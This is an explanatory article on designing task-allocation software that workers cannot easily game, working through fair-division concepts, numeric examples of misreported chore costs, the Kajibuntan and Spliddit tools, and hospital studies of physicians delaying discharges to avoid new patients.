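# Designing AI task allocation that team members cannot easily game

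## Unwanted work, private information and what a guarantee promises

Task allocation software decides who in a group does which piece of work. Hospitals use it to write nurses' rosters, airlines to give pilots their trips and support desks to route tickets. In research on fair division, a *chore* is a task that someone must do and everyone would rather avoid, such as the night shift, the difficult client or cleaning the bathroom at home. People have a reason to exaggerate how much a chore bothers them, and only they really know how much it does. When the exaggeration works, a colleague gets the chore instead.

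An *assignment rule* is the fixed procedure for assigning chores based on what people tell or show the software (economists call it a mechanism). A *report* is any input that affects the result, such as a ranking of shifts, a claim to be busy on Friday, or a queue of open tickets that looks full. A person's *cost* for a chore is how burdensome it is to them.

### Software that hands out work

A policy brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, describes a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. About 90% of US managers said their firms had tools that instruct workers by allocating schedules, activities or clients, compared with an average of 69% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 25% in Japan. The category is broad, and many of these tools may involve no AI.

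Some of the systems are optimisers, programs that search for the best schedule under a list of conditions and penalties. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes one that builds four-week rosters and is on trial in six of a Japanese hospital's 19 wards. Nurses name shifts they want and shifts they want to avoid. The program treats these requests mainly as hard constraints, which a roster must meet. An even spread of weekend rest days is only a soft constraint, which a roster can break at a penalty. One nurse's request therefore normally takes priority over giving another an equal share of weekends off.

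Other systems learn part of the rule from data. *Accelerated windowing for the crew rostering problem with machine learning* (2025) covers airline rosters in which a neural network estimates how desirable it is to give a particular pilot a particular activity. A day-by-day procedure then uses those estimates to assign trips and days off. The training reward accounts for satisfaction, so data about what satisfies pilots is also a report, whether or not the pilots think of it as one.

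Goel, Alimohammadi and Daw (2026), in *ASTOR*, use a language model to translate a written scheduling problem into a formal structure, which ordinary code compiles for an optimiser. For their nurse-rostering tests, they took published requests with numerical weights of 1, 2 and 3, rewrote them as "slightly prefers," "prefers" and "strongly prefers," and withheld the numbers, so the model had to infer the strength of each request from the wording. In a ward that ran this way, a nurse's choice of adverb would be part of the preference they report.

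The agent in *StaffPro* (2025) assigns tasks while estimating workers' skills and preferences from written feedback, since nobody can observe the true values. Fortune (2026) reports that an AI agent named Luna hired two full-time workers at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, although Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, formally employs them. Moneywise adds that Luna failed to schedule any staff for the shop's second day.

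The theorems about assignment rules apply to all of these systems because they concern only which reports lead to which assignments, but they require the rule to be fixed. A language model that handles the same request differently from one day to the next hardly counts as a fixed rule, and nobody can prove much about its procedure without being able to write it down.

### Chores are not goods with a minus sign

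Most work on fair division concerns goods, meaning things people want. Mishra, Padala and Gujar (2023), in *Fair Allocation of goods and chores*, warn that chores call for quite different methods and can't be treated simply as goods with negative value.

One reason is that a designer who shares out goods can throw some away. *When is Truthfully Allocating Chores no Harder than Goods?* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule for divisible goods that keeps people honest by leaving some of the goods unallocated, which has the same effect as a fine. A hospital can't leave a night shift unassigned. The usual formal model of chores, which *Truthful-in-Expectation MMS Allocations for Chores* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also adopts, therefore requires the rule to assign every chore and forbids payments. Someone who dislikes the goods on offer can take nothing, but nobody can decline chores,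 because everyone would prefer to have none.

These restrictions match real workplaces fairly well. *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design* (Highsmith, 2026) studies US foster care agencies, where a supervisor assigns each child's case to a caseworker. The agencies have fixed budgets, so they can't pay more for the hard cases, and they can't safely turn a child away.

The designer also cannot see how hard a task would be for a particular person. One caseworker in a survey that Highsmith quotes had a baby die on their caseload, and their unit manager still asks before assigning them a case with a baby. A count of open cases would not show this, so someone has to tell the software, and software that acts on such statements will also act on false ones.

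### Ana, Ben and three chores

Ana and Ben work on the same small team. Three chores need doing this week, and the table shows, in points, how burdensome each chore truly is for each person.

| | Weekend on-call shift | Data cleaning | Meeting minutes | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 40 | 35 | 25 | 100 |

The last column assumes that costs are *additive*, meaning that the cost of a bundle is the sum of its chores' costs. Real burdens often aren't additive. For example, two night shifts in a row can be more than twice as bad as one. Researchers assume additivity anyway, largely because people would otherwise have to report too much. Mishra and colleagues point out that with 30 items, a complete report without additivity would need a separate value for each of more than a billion bundles.

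If the software knew these numbers, it could give each chore to whoever minds it less. Ben would take the shift (40), and Ana would take the data cleaning (30) and the minutes (20). The total of 90 is the lowest possible. This honest solution is the benchmark for everything else.

The theory of goods does help in this small case. If the chores were prizes and each went to whoever reported the higher number, Ana would win the shift, and Ben would win the cleaning and the minutes. Swapping the two bundles gives Ben the shift and Ana the rest, and the total is again 90. Li and colleagues prove that for two people this swap turns any honest rule for goods into an honest rule for chores, and vice versa. With three people, there is no single other person to swap with. For chores that can be divided, Li and colleagues instead split each person's bundle evenly among everyone else, but a weekend shift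 can't always be split between two colleagues.

### Fair to whom, and efficient how

Someone *envies* a colleague if the colleague's bundle would be less of a burden to them than their own. Indivisible chores make some envy unavoidable, as when there is one chore and two people, so researchers use a weaker standard. An assignment is *envy-free up to one chore*, or EF1, if any envy disappears once one chore is removed from the envious person's own bundle. Suppose Ana gets the shift and Ben gets the other two chores. Ben envies Ana because his burden is 60 and would be only 40 in her place. Without the data cleaning, his burden would fall to 25, which is less than 40, so the assignment is EF1. If Ben instead had the shift and the cleaning while Ana wrote the minutes, EF1 would fail, because even without the shift his burden would be 35, compared with 25 for the minutes.

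The *maximin share*, or MMS, is the smallest burden a person could guarantee themselves if they split the chores into as many bundles as there are people and then received the worst one. It doesn't depend on what colleagues are assigned. Ana would put the shift in one bundle and the rest in the other, with a burden of 50 each, so Ana's MMS is 50. Ben would split the chores the same way, but for Ben the burdens are 40 and 60. Every other split leaves a bundle of at least 65, so Ben's MMS is 60. An assignment meets the MMS standard if nobody bears more than their own MMS. With three or more people, such an assignment may not exist, so theorems usually guarantee only that nobody bears more than some multiple of their MMS.

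An assignment is *Pareto efficient* if no other assignment makes someone better off and nobody worse off. This requirement is weaker than it sounds. Giving Ben all three chores is Pareto efficient, because moving any of them to Ana would make her worse off.

Two people and three chores allow only eight assignments:

| Ana does | Ben does | Ana's cost | Ben's cost | Total | EF1 | MMS | Pareto efficient |
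|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cleaning, minutes | shift | 50 | 40 | 90 | yes | yes | yes |
| cleaning | shift, minutes | 30 | 65 | 95 | yes | no | yes |
| minutes | shift, cleaning | 20 | 75 | 95 | no | no | yes |
| nothing | everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | no | no | yes |
| everything | nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | no | no | yes |
| shift, minutes | cleaning | 70 | 35 | 105 | yes | no | yes |
| shift, cleaning | minutes | 80 | 25 | 105 | no | no | yes |
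| shift | cleaning, minutes | 50 | 60 | 110 | yes | yes | no |

Seven of the eight assignments are Pareto efficient. The one in the last row is not, although it is fair by both of the other tests. If Ana and Ben traded bundles, Ana would stay at 50 and Ben would drop from 60 to 40. The assignment with the lowest total burden is also fair here, but only by luck. If Ana minded every chore a little less than Ben did, the assignment with the lowest total burden would give Ana all of them.

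Adding Ana's 50 to Ben's 40 in the total column only makes sense if a point means the same to both of them. Giving each person 100 points to spread over the chores is only a convention for making their points comparable. The last three columns, EF1, MMS and Pareto efficiency, don't need this assumption because they compare a person's points only with that person's other points.

*Balance* can be defined without knowing how burdensome each person finds each task. It means that everyone does the same number of tasks or, if the employer gives each task a weight, the same total workload. If the employer counts the shift as eight hours, the cleaning as five and the minutes as three, an exactly balanced assignment gives one person the shift and the other person the cleaning and the minutes. Two assignments do this, and they are the best and the worst in the table. Highsmith defends balance as a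 goal partly because caseworkers can see how many cases their colleagues get but can't see their colleagues' preferences. Anyone can check balance from the roster, without relying on what people report about their burdens.

### Honesty, with and without a coin

A rule is *strategyproof* if no one can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The least-cost rule that produced the total of 90 is not strategyproof, because Ana can avoid work by overstating a cost. A rule that always gives Ana the shift and Ben the rest is strategyproof, because it ignores all reports.

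A rule that uses chance can fall in between. Suppose the software uses Ana's report to sort the three chores into two piles, then flips a fair coin to decide who takes which pile. Whatever Ana reports, Ana has an even chance of getting each chore, so Ana's expected cost is half of 100, or 50. Such a rule is *truthful in expectation*, meaning that nobody can reduce their expected cost by misreporting. It isn't strategyproof in the strict sense. If the piles are "shift and minutes" and "cleaning", an unlucky toss leaves Ana with a cost of 70, when a different report could have put the shift in its own pile and limited the cost to 50. Someone who dreads a bad draw may therefore still want to misreport, even though it gains nothing on average.

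A property of a lottery can hold *ex ante*, before the draw, or *ex post*, after the draw and for every possible result. If two people toss a coin to decide who does all three chores, the arrangement is fair ex ante, because each has an expected burden of 50 and neither envies the other. Ex post, one person has a burden of 100 and the other has none. People live with the ex post assignment, so a guarantee that holds only ex ante may be little comfort to whoever loses the toss.

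The *efficiency loss* of a rule is how much its total burden exceeds the lowest total possible with honest reports. The rule that always gives Ana the shift produces a total of 110, compared with a best of 90, so its efficiency loss is 20. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides who takes the shift, and the winner does the other two chores. The total is then 90 or 110 with equal chance, which averages 100, for an efficiency loss of 10. Li and colleagues instead divide the best total by the actual total (90/110, or about 0.82, for the fixed rule) and take the worst value over every set of burdens people might have. By that measure the fixed rule scores zero, because it would give Ana the shift even if Ben didn't mind it at all. A worst case can be far from anything that happens in a real team, so it helps to know whether a theorem's figure is a worst case.

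### Which guarantees, and at what price

A designer would like one rule to produce honest reports, fair bundles, balanced workloads and a low total burden. How much of this is possible depends on which guarantees a rule can give together and how much each one adds to the total burden.

Highsmith proves that no rule can be Pareto efficient ex post, balanced in the long run and strategyproof all at once. The proof defines strategyproofness over expected outcomes, so the result also applies to rules that use lotteries. However, it assumes that workers place a positive value on every task, which fits a caseworker who prefers some cases to others better than it fits tasks that are purely a burden.

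Others are possible. For two people, Lin and colleagues give a rule that is truthful in expectation and never leaves anyone with more than 4/3 of their MMS, which is at most about 67 for Ana and 80 for Ben. For any number of people, they guarantee at most 1.97 times the MMS. In very large groups, their rule does this by giving everyone an equal overall chance of each chore, so the total burden is, on average, the same as if each chore were assigned at random.

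## Finding out what people can misreport

A proof that a rule is strategyproof covers only the reports in the mathematical model. If the real program also reads a calendar or a ticket queue, people can enter false information there, which the proof doesn't cover. So before choosing a rule, a designer should list every input that a person can change.

Designers can look for what people can misreport by checking, for each field the program reads, whether a person could change the value while the facts stayed the same. They can then take the data behind an old roster, change that value for one person, and run the program again. If that person's burden falls, comparing the two rosters shows who picked up the work.

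| Input | A typical misreport | Who gains | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated costs | Calling a shift unbearable when it is only annoying | The person exaggerating | Whoever reports the next-lowest cost |
| Availability | Blocking out Friday for an invented commitment | The person who gets Friday off | The few colleagues still free on Friday |
| Apparent workload | Leaving finished tickets open | The person whose queue looks full | Colleagues who close tickets promptly |
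| Measured performance | Doing a chore slowly or badly | The person who stops getting that chore | Colleagues who do it well, and anyone relying on the work |
| Coordinated bids | Friends agreeing on what to report | The friends | Everyone outside the agreement |
| Free-text excuses | Embellishing a story about a bad back | The better storyteller | Colleagues who wrote one plain sentence |

Measured performance is easy to overlook as something people can misreport, because nobody types it into a form. A system like StaffPro, which estimates workers' skills from written feedback, could rate someone as bad at data cleaning when they were only careless on purpose. The colleague who did it properly would then get more of that work.

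### Exaggerating everything, and then exaggerating carefully

Stated burdens are the simplest input to study. Suppose the software gives each chore to whoever reports the lower burden, and people may enter any number. Ana reports 100 for each of the three chores. Ben reports honestly, so he gets all three, and his burden rises from 40 to 100 while Ana's falls from 50 to 0. If Ben notices what Ana is doing, both will enter the largest number the form accepts, and their reports will no longer show how much each of them minds each chore.

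An obvious repair is to make each person's numbers add up to 100. Ana can then raise one number only by lowering another. Since Ben's numbers also add up to 100, hers can't all be higher than his, so she can no longer get rid of everything. But she can still choose what to keep:

| | On-call shift | Data cleaning | Meeting minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's true cost | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Ana's report | 41 | 36 | 23 |
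| Ben's honest report | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Who gets the chore | Ben | Ben | Ana |

Ana keeps only the minutes, and her true burden falls from 50 to 20. Ben now has the shift and the cleaning, so his rises from 40 to 75. The total rises from 90 to 95. A manager who watched only the total would see a small loss of efficiency and could easily miss that Ben's burden had nearly doubled.

Ana needs good information about Ben's numbers for this lie to work, because her first two numbers beat his by only one point each. Suppose Ben's true costs were 44, 31 and 25 instead. If Ana reported honestly, she would still do the cleaning and the minutes, at a cost of 50. With her false report, she would get the shift and the minutes, at a cost of 70.

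Repetition makes lying much safer. Say Ana reports honestly in the first week. From the roster she can tell that Ben's number for the shift is below 50 and his number for the minutes is above 20. In the second week she reports 50, 49 and 1. If Ben's report hasn't changed, the shift still goes to him and the minutes still go to her, so she can't do worse than before. Unless he reported 49 or more for the cleaning, he gets that too, and Ana's burden falls to 20 without her learning his exact numbers.

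If Ben works out what Ana is doing, he can misreport too, giving 51, 30 and 19. Ana then gets the shift and the minutes, at a true cost of 70, and Ben does only the cleaning, at 35. The total is now 105, compared with 90 when both were honest, and Ana is worse off than she was then.

### Kajibuntan, an app for dividing housework

Real programs use more careful rules than "lowest report gets the chore". Igarashi and Yokoyama (2023) present *Kajibuntan* (Japanese for "division of household chores"), a web app that helps couples divide housework. The couple picks chores from a list of 52. Each partner then enters how many minutes each chore takes them and marks it "like", "neutral" or "dislike". Early testers had trouble with the idea of a cost, so the app asks about time and feelings separately. It multiplies the minutes by 1 for "like", 2 for "neutral" or 3 for "dislike".

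The app shows each partner a pie chart of their current burden and proposes other ways to divide the work. One of its proposals comes from a procedure called *discrete adjusted winner*. Aziz, Caragiannis and colleagues (2018), in *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores*, adapted it from an older method for two people sharing divisible goods. Kajibuntan's version works like this:

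1. Toss a coin to name one partner the "loser" and the other the "winner". Give the loser every chore.
2. For each chore, divide the winner's cost by the loser's cost. Put the chores in order from the lowest ratio to the highest, so that the ones the winner minds least, relative to the loser, come first.
3. Move chores to the winner in that order until the assignment is EF1 for the loser, meaning that removing one chore from the loser's bundle would end any envy.
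4. Keep going, but stop just before a move that would make the winner envious or widen the gap between the partners' burdens. For this comparison, each burden is a share of that person's own total.

The original procedure stops after step 3. Igarashi and Yokoyama added the coin toss because the loser tends to end up with more work, and they added step 4 to bring the result closer to no envy.

The ordering in step 2 makes the result Pareto efficient. At every point, each chore the winner holds has a ratio no higher than any chore the loser still holds, so no trade can help one partner without hurting the other. The ordering also limits the winner's envy in step 3. A chore moves only if the loser's remaining chores would still look heavier to the loser than what the winner already has. Because of the ordering, they look heavier to the winner as well. The winner can therefore become envious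 only because of the chore just moved, and removing it would end the envy.

So the app's proposal is always EF1 and Pareto efficient *for the costs that the partners enter*. Igarashi and Yokoyama offer no guarantee against lying, and it isn't hard to find a lie that works.

### A lie that Kajibuntan's guarantees allow

Mika and Jun have three chores to divide. Both need 60 minutes for the cooking, 20 for the laundry and 50 for the bathroom. The table gives their costs after the app has multiplied minutes by feelings:

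| | Cooking | Laundry | Bathroom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mika, honest | 60 (like) | 40 (neutral) | 150 (dislike) | 250 |
| Mika, lying | 120 (neutral) | 60 (dislike) | 150 (dislike) | 330 |
| Jun, honest | 180 (dislike) | 60 (dislike) | 100 (neutral) | 340 |

In the honest case, with Mika as the winner, Jun starts with all the chores. The ratios of Mika's cost to Jun's are 0.33 for cooking, 0.67 for laundry and 1.5 for the bathroom, so cooking moves to Mika first. She now bears 24% of her total cost (60 out of 250) and Jun bears 47% of his (160 out of 340). Jun no longer envies Mika, and the original procedure would stop here. Kajibuntan also moves the laundry, because that narrows the gap, leaving Mika at 40% and Jun at 29%. Moving the bathroom would leave Mika with everything, so the app stops. Mika cooks and does the laundry, and Jun cleans the bathroom.

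Now Mika lies. The app still moves the cooking first, but it makes up 36% of her inflated total. Adding the laundry would bring her apparent share to 55%, more than half, so she would appear to envy Jun. The app stops there, and Jun keeps the laundry.

If the coin makes Jun the winner, the chores move in the other direction, but the results are the same. Mika therefore benefits from lying however the coin lands, so the procedure isn't even truthful in expectation. Her true cost falls from 100 to 60, Jun's rises from 100 to 160, and the total rises from 200 to 220.

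Mika moved every answer one step towards "dislike" except the one for the bathroom, which was already at that end of the scale. This raised her other costs, so the bathroom became a smaller share of her total. Multiplying all her costs by the same number would have had no effect, because the app uses only the order of the ratios and each person's share of their own total.

She could have misreported the minutes instead, with the same effect. Two hours of cooking she likes and one hour of cooking she feels neutral about both come to 120. Jun could time the cooking, but he has no way to check how much she enjoys it. A designer should note whether anyone else can check each input.

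Jun would have a hard time spotting the lie from the result. He bears 47% of his total, so his pie chart shows less than half and he doesn't envy Mika. The new assignment is still envy-free and Pareto efficient by the couple's true costs, so testing the app's output for fairness wouldn't reveal the lie either.

The guarantee still limits the damage. The app measures Jun's envy by his own numbers, so if he is honest, no report from Mika can leave him with a bundle that fails EF1 for him. The rule that gave each chore to the person with the lower report did not protect Ben in this way. Ana's lie left him with the shift and the cleaning, a bundle that fails EF1.

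### What Kajibuntan's users said

The app began as part of a programme on the Japanese broadcaster NHK in May 2022 and soon had almost 13,000 unique visitors. About 60% of the 131 people who answered a questionnaire said the app was useful for discussing housework. They were roughly 1% of visitors, probably the more interested ones, and the result gives little evidence of whether people answered honestly. University of Tokyo's *Designing algorithm to split chores, create harmony in the home* (2025), a feature about Igarashi's work, adds that some users found the input too complicated or the list of chores too detailed.

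Igarashi and Yokoyama write that "eliciting agents' true preferences is a critical challenge". This can be hard even when nobody is lying. In their example, some chores go together, such as cooking and buying groceries, and a form that asks about each chore separately can't record that. Someone who wants both chores or neither can't say so accurately and may adjust their numbers to get a sensible result, which would look much like Mika's lie in the data.

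Couples can also discuss a proposal and swap chores manually in the app, so a bad proposal isn't binding. A bad roster would be a bigger problem at a hospital that publishes it straight from the software.

### Spliddit and its multipliers

Spliddit is a free website, started at Carnegie Mellon University, that uses methods from fair division research. When it launched in 2014, it had tools for dividing rent, goods and credit for joint work. Shah (2017), in *Making the World Fairer*, writes that the team added a tool for chores because medical practitioners asked for one. The tool suits on-call shifts as well as housework.

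The tool asked people to compare chores in pairs by saying how many times they would do one to get out of the other. Carnegie Mellon University gave the example of someone who would wash the dishes three times to get out of mowing the lawn. *Equitable Allocations of Indivisible Chores* (Freeman, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) describes how the tool used the answers at that time. It turned them into burden scores that added up to 100 for each person. It then found the lowest burden that everyone could share equally if chores were divisible, and used each person's fraction of a chore as their probability of being assigned the whole chore in a lottery. Before the draw, everyone had the same expected burden, according to their own reports.

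When Ana and Ben report honestly, this method gives Ben the shift and Ana the minutes. Ana also has about an 85% chance of getting the cleaning. Each then has an expected cost of about 45.4.

The report that helped Ana before (41, 36 and 23) would now hurt her. It makes the cleaning look like the chore she minds most compared with Ben, so the lottery gives him the cleaning and gives her about a 64% chance of getting the shift. With the minutes, her true expected burden would be about 52.1. A milder lie of 42, 34 and 24 works better. It lowers her chance of having to do the cleaning to about 74%, which reduces her expected burden to 42.2 and raises Ben's to 49.1. Ana gains by moving her numbers towards Ben's, but only until the order of the ratios changes.

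Ana gains only about three points here, compared with 30 under the simpler rule. This difference shows that a designer has to search for lies again whenever the rule changes. The method may still be unsafe in general, since people with other costs could gain more.

### Did Spliddit's users lie?

At least in a laboratory, some people misreport their preferences when an algorithm divides things among a group. Lee and Baykal (2017), in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, had groups of two to five people use Spliddit to divide rent, chores, snacks or credit for a game, and then interviewed each person alone. The analysis covers 55 people, 11 of whom divided chores in an imaginary shared flat. Some participants tried to enter their preferences accurately, but others "strategized their input" to get what they wanted, avoid competition or help someone else in the group.

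The strategies often failed. Spliddit doesn't show people each other's inputs, and participants found it hard to predict what others would enter. Ana's 52.1 is a similar mistake.

Lee and Baykal don't say how many people strategized. The participants dividing chores were mostly strangers who would never have to do the work, so they had little reason to lie and little chance to learn how, unlike staff who share a night rota for years.

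Honest answers also skewed the result for the whole group when people expressed a strong dislike with an extreme multiplier, such as being willing to cook ten times to avoid dusting once. The tool also had people compare every chore with one it had picked at random, and one participant complained of "always" comparing things with dishwashing. An extreme number could therefore reflect a lie, a strong feeling or a side effect of the form.

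This also matters for research because Spliddit's records have become a standard set of test cases. Freeman and colleagues started with 2,889 chore divisions from the site, and *Fully Distributed Tâtonnement for Chores Markets* (2026) uses a set of 670. Researchers who test a method on this data measure its fairness by the preferences people reported. If some of those people misreported strategically, the results could be different under their true preferences.

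Shah, who worked on Spliddit, argues that provable fairness often encourages people to be honest. Roommates who don't know each other's preferences may want to tell the truth about the rooms because doing so ensures they won't envy anyone. This argument is reasonable for a group that uses the site once, but much weaker for a weekly rota. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the chores tool's small inequalities tend to even out when a group repeats the process regularly, but Ana also learned what she could get away with by using it on a regular schedule.

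The site went offline in 2022. Procaccia, one of its founders, has since announced that it is working again with a "vastly improved" algorithm for chores, so the calculations for Ana and Ben apply to the older version.

With Spliddit's tool for sharing credit, each person says how to divide the credit among the *others*, and nobody's report affects their own share, so lying can't get anyone more credit. But Goldman and Procaccia (2014) point out in *Spliddit* that if researchers use the shares to decide the order of names on a paper, an author can move up the order by pushing a colleague's share below their own. The same could happen at work if staff rated each other's contributions and the person with the lowest rating got the night shift. A designer's list therefore has to include how people will use the results, as well as what they type in.

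## Checking availability and workload

A rule can be strategyproof about preferences and still fail if people can choose when they count as available.

Suppose the software tosses a separate coin for each of the three chores Ana and Ben share. Nothing they say about their costs can change the result, and each has an expected burden of 50. Then Ana adds a fake meeting to her calendar during the hours scheduled for data cleaning. Ben is now certain to get the cleaning, and the software tosses coins only for the other two chores. Ana's expected burden drops to 35 and Ben's rises to 67.5.

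Falsely claiming to be unavailable also works against the rule that gives each chore to whoever reports the lower burden for it. If Ana says she is unavailable for the cleaning, her total burden falls from 50 to 20 and Ben's rises from 40 to 75. She gained the same amount earlier by misreporting her burdens, but that required knowing roughly what Ben would report, whereas claiming to be unavailable requires no knowledge about him.

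Marking a person unavailable for a task has the same effect as recording an infinite dislike of it. Requiring each person's ratings to add up to 100 limits how far they can exaggerate a dislike, but it doesn't stop them from blocking out their calendar.

A designer can't ignore availability, because some people really are on leave, in surgery or asleep after a night shift. But other people can at least partly observe whether someone is busy, which is rarely true of how much that person hates a chore. The designer has to work out who can observe it and how much effort checking takes.

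### Looking busy in an emergency department

The most detailed evidence on faked workload comes from a large American teaching hospital, where *Teamwork and Moral Hazard* (Chan, 2016) compared two ways of assigning emergency patients to physicians. An earlier manuscript, *Teamwork and Moral Hazard among Emergency Department Physicians* (Chan, 2014), describes the setting and model at length.

The department had two units, called pods, and usually two physicians worked in each. In the "nurse-managed" system, every bed belonged to one of the two physicians, so a triage nurse who chose a bed also chose the physician. In the "self-managed" system, the nurse only sent the patient to the pod, and the two physicians decided who would take the case. The Alpha pod was self-managed throughout, while the Bravo pod switched from nurse-managed to self-managed in March 2010.

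Most of the physicians worked in both pods, and their pay scheme stayed the same. Chan could therefore compare the change in Bravo with what happened in Alpha over the same months and separate the effect of the system from the effect of the people. The data covered 380,699 visits over six years.

Patients' stays were 11 to 15% (20 to 25 minutes) shorter when physicians divided the patients themselves. Stanford Health Policy's *Increasing efficiency in the ER though teamwork among physicians*, an account of the published article, gives the same range. Chan found no significant change in costs, hospital admissions, return visits or deaths, but the estimate for deaths was imprecise and could not exclude an increase of a little under 0.8 percentage points, on a base of 2%.

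Who assigned patients affected how long they stayed, because the nurse could see on a screen how many patients each physician had. A physician who kept a patient who was ready to leave looked full, so the next patient was more likely to go to the colleague. Chan calls this "foot-dragging".

Chan tested for foot-dragging by checking whether stays grew longer when many new patients were waiting, since physicians gain more from delay at those times. In the nurse-managed system, each extra patient who had arrived at triage in the past hour made stays 0.6% longer. This held even after Chan accounted for the patients who actually reached the pod, so the physicians were responding to work they expected, whether or not they got it. Physicians in the self-managed system showed no such response. Once Chan allowed for this difference, the gap between the two systems was statistically indistinguishable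 from zero, so foot-dragging explains roughly all of it.

Physicians in the nurse-managed system responded about five times as strongly to expected work when they had no colleague in the same pod. But the response disappeared when only one physician was on duty in the entire department, because there was nobody to push the work onto. Crowding and tiredness do not easily explain this disappearance, since a lone physician would feel them at least as much.

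A support desk that routes each new ticket to whoever has the fewest open tickets is in the same position as the nurse, because it relies on a count that the team members control.

### React less to apparent workload

The obvious policy is to send every new patient to whoever looks freer. Chan's model shows why this can be a mistake.

Two physicians each have one patient. One patient needs more time than the other, and the difference is the workload gap, *g*. A third patient arrives at a random moment during that gap, when the physician with the easier case should already be free. The nurse can't see how hard the cases are, only who still has a patient. If one physician looks free and the other looks busy, the nurse sends the new patient to the free one with probability *p*. If both look busy, each is equally likely to get the new patient.

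The physician with the easier case can delay the discharge by some time *d*. Delay has a cost of *d*² in the model, because keeping a patient too long is bad for everyone. Getting the new patient has a cost of *K*. Each extra moment of delay lowers the chance of getting the new patient by (*p* − ½)/*g*, which saves *K*(*p* − ½)/*g*, and it adds 2*d* to the cost of delay. The physician stops delaying when the two are equal, which gives

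*d* = *K*(*p* − ½) / 2*g*.

With a workload gap of 1 and a new-patient cost of 4, the results are:

| Probability of sending the patient to whoever looks freer | Delay | Chance that the patient goes to whoever is truly freer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |

If the nurse always picks the physician who looks freer, the delay is 1, which is the entire gap. The physician with the easier case then looks busy the whole time, so the patient has a 50% chance of going to the right one. If the nurse picks the freer-looking physician with probability 0.75 instead, the delay halves. Both physicians still look busy for half of the gap, and the chance stays at 50%. For the other half, it is 75%. The average chance therefore rises from 50% to 62.5% because the nurse pays less attention to the count.

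Chan's formula for the best probability is ½ + *g*²/*K*, which is 0.75 here. The best probability would be lower if the nurse also cared about the patient stuck in bed during the delay. If the burden of a new patient on the physician were only 2, the formula would give 1, and the nurse could safely trust the count. So the advice to react less applies where a new task is a heavy burden compared with the workload differences the software is trying to even out.

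The nurse has to commit to this policy in advance, but it is hard to keep to. Once one physician has discharged a patient and the other hasn't, the nurse knows who is freer and will want to send that physician the new patient every time. If physicians expect that, they go back to delaying. A program can stick to 0.75 more easily than a person can, but a manager who notices an idle worker being passed over may change the setting.

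New patients went to the physician with the shorter list in both systems, but less consistently in the nurse-managed one, where the lists were less reliable. This pattern also fits the model.

### The last hours of a shift

Physicians are also less available near the end of a shift than the roster suggests. *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* (Chan, 2018) reports that physicians in the department it examined accepted fewer patients as the end approached. They had good reason to, since they were expected to finish with any patient they accepted and got no overtime pay. The 2015 working paper version adds that they often stayed two or three hours late.

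The working paper also gives a reason not to treat this as shirking and make physicians take more patients. The patients they did accept in the last hour had stays about 45% shorter. But those patients had 1.4 more orders for tests and treatments (the average was 13.5) and were 5.7 percentage points more likely to be admitted to the hospital (the average was 27%). Their care cost about 23% more. Physicians in a hurry to leave were using tests and hospital beds in place of their own time.

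In the published version, Chan estimates that physicians were willing to use hospital resources worth more than six times their market wage to save an hour of their own time just after they would normally have finished (the working paper's estimate was eight times). In the working paper's simulations, assigning enough late patients to keep a physician an hour longer added about $5,500 in hospital spending per shift. Chan concludes that the physicians slacked off by about the right amount, given that nobody could dictate how carefully they treated the patients they took.

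Giving doctors more overlap with the next shift worked better than forcing the work on them. When a colleague had arrived at least four hours before the end of a doctor's shift, Chan found no increase in tests or admissions for patients taken late in that shift.

Physicians may also pick healthier patients near the end of a shift. Chan found little sign of this, but *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* reports that patients seen at the end of a shift were on average 5.1 years younger than those seen at the start, and had about half the odds of being in one of the two most urgent categories. This doesn't undermine Chan's cost figures, since healthier patients should have cost less, not more. But a colleague on the next shift could inherit harder patients as well as more of them.

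### Colleagues who can see the work

One remedy is to let people divide tasks among themselves when they can see each other's real workload. This cost Chan's hospital almost nothing, because it only had to tell two physicians that they now shared their beds. Chan estimates the saving at about $570,000 a year. In May 2011, the department moved both pods to the nurse-managed system, but it found that this slowed them down and reversed the decision in January 2012.

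The arrangement could have let physicians avoid work in a new way, by waiting for each other to pick up the next patient. Chan found no sign of this, as the time before a physician's first order for a patient didn't rise. But foot-dragging took a few months to fade in Bravo, and during that time, surprisingly, physicians with more patients were more likely to get new ones. Chan suggests that colleagues who had noticed the foot-dragging may have left new patients for the physicians doing it.

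A dashboard that shows everyone's open tasks would probably not have the same effect. Anyone in the physicians' department could already look up everyone else's patients on a computer, and foot-dragging was still far worse when the colleague was in another pod. The difference seems to have come from being close enough to notice whether someone was really busy. A remote team has no equivalent of this unless its members work on the same cases.

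Peer pressure can also do harm. Silver (2020), in *Haste or Waste?*, found that colleagues who led an emergency physician to work faster also led them to order fewer tests and spend less, and that these cuts led to patient deaths. A designer who tries this remedy should therefore measure the quality of the work as well as its speed. Battiston, Blanes i Vidal and Lucchese found that employees in an emergency department made an effort for fellow employees but not for contractors, so a team with many temporary staff may benefit less from watching each other.

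### Making avoided work wait

Another remedy is to make sure that avoiding a task doesn't get rid of it. *The Diseconomies of Queue Pooling* (Song, Tucker and Murrell, 2013) describes a hospital in northern California where triage nurses assigned patients to physicians in a fixed order, regardless of who looked busy. This should have removed the incentive to work slowly, except late in a shift. Nurses assigned each patient only when a bed became free, and physicians got no new patients in the last two hours of a shift, so a physician who slowed down just before that cutoff could leave patients in the waiting room for the next shift.

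In August 2008 the hospital began assigning each patient to a physician at triage, before the patient had a bed. Physicians then had to see the patients waiting for them, no matter how slowly the work went. Stays became 10% shorter relative to those in a unit for minor cases, where the system hadn't changed. A typical patient of medium severity stayed 32 minutes less.

This finding is consistent with Chan's, although one hospital got faster by letting physicians share patients and the other by assigning each patient to one physician earlier. In both hospitals, the old system rewarded slow physicians with less work, and the new one didn't.

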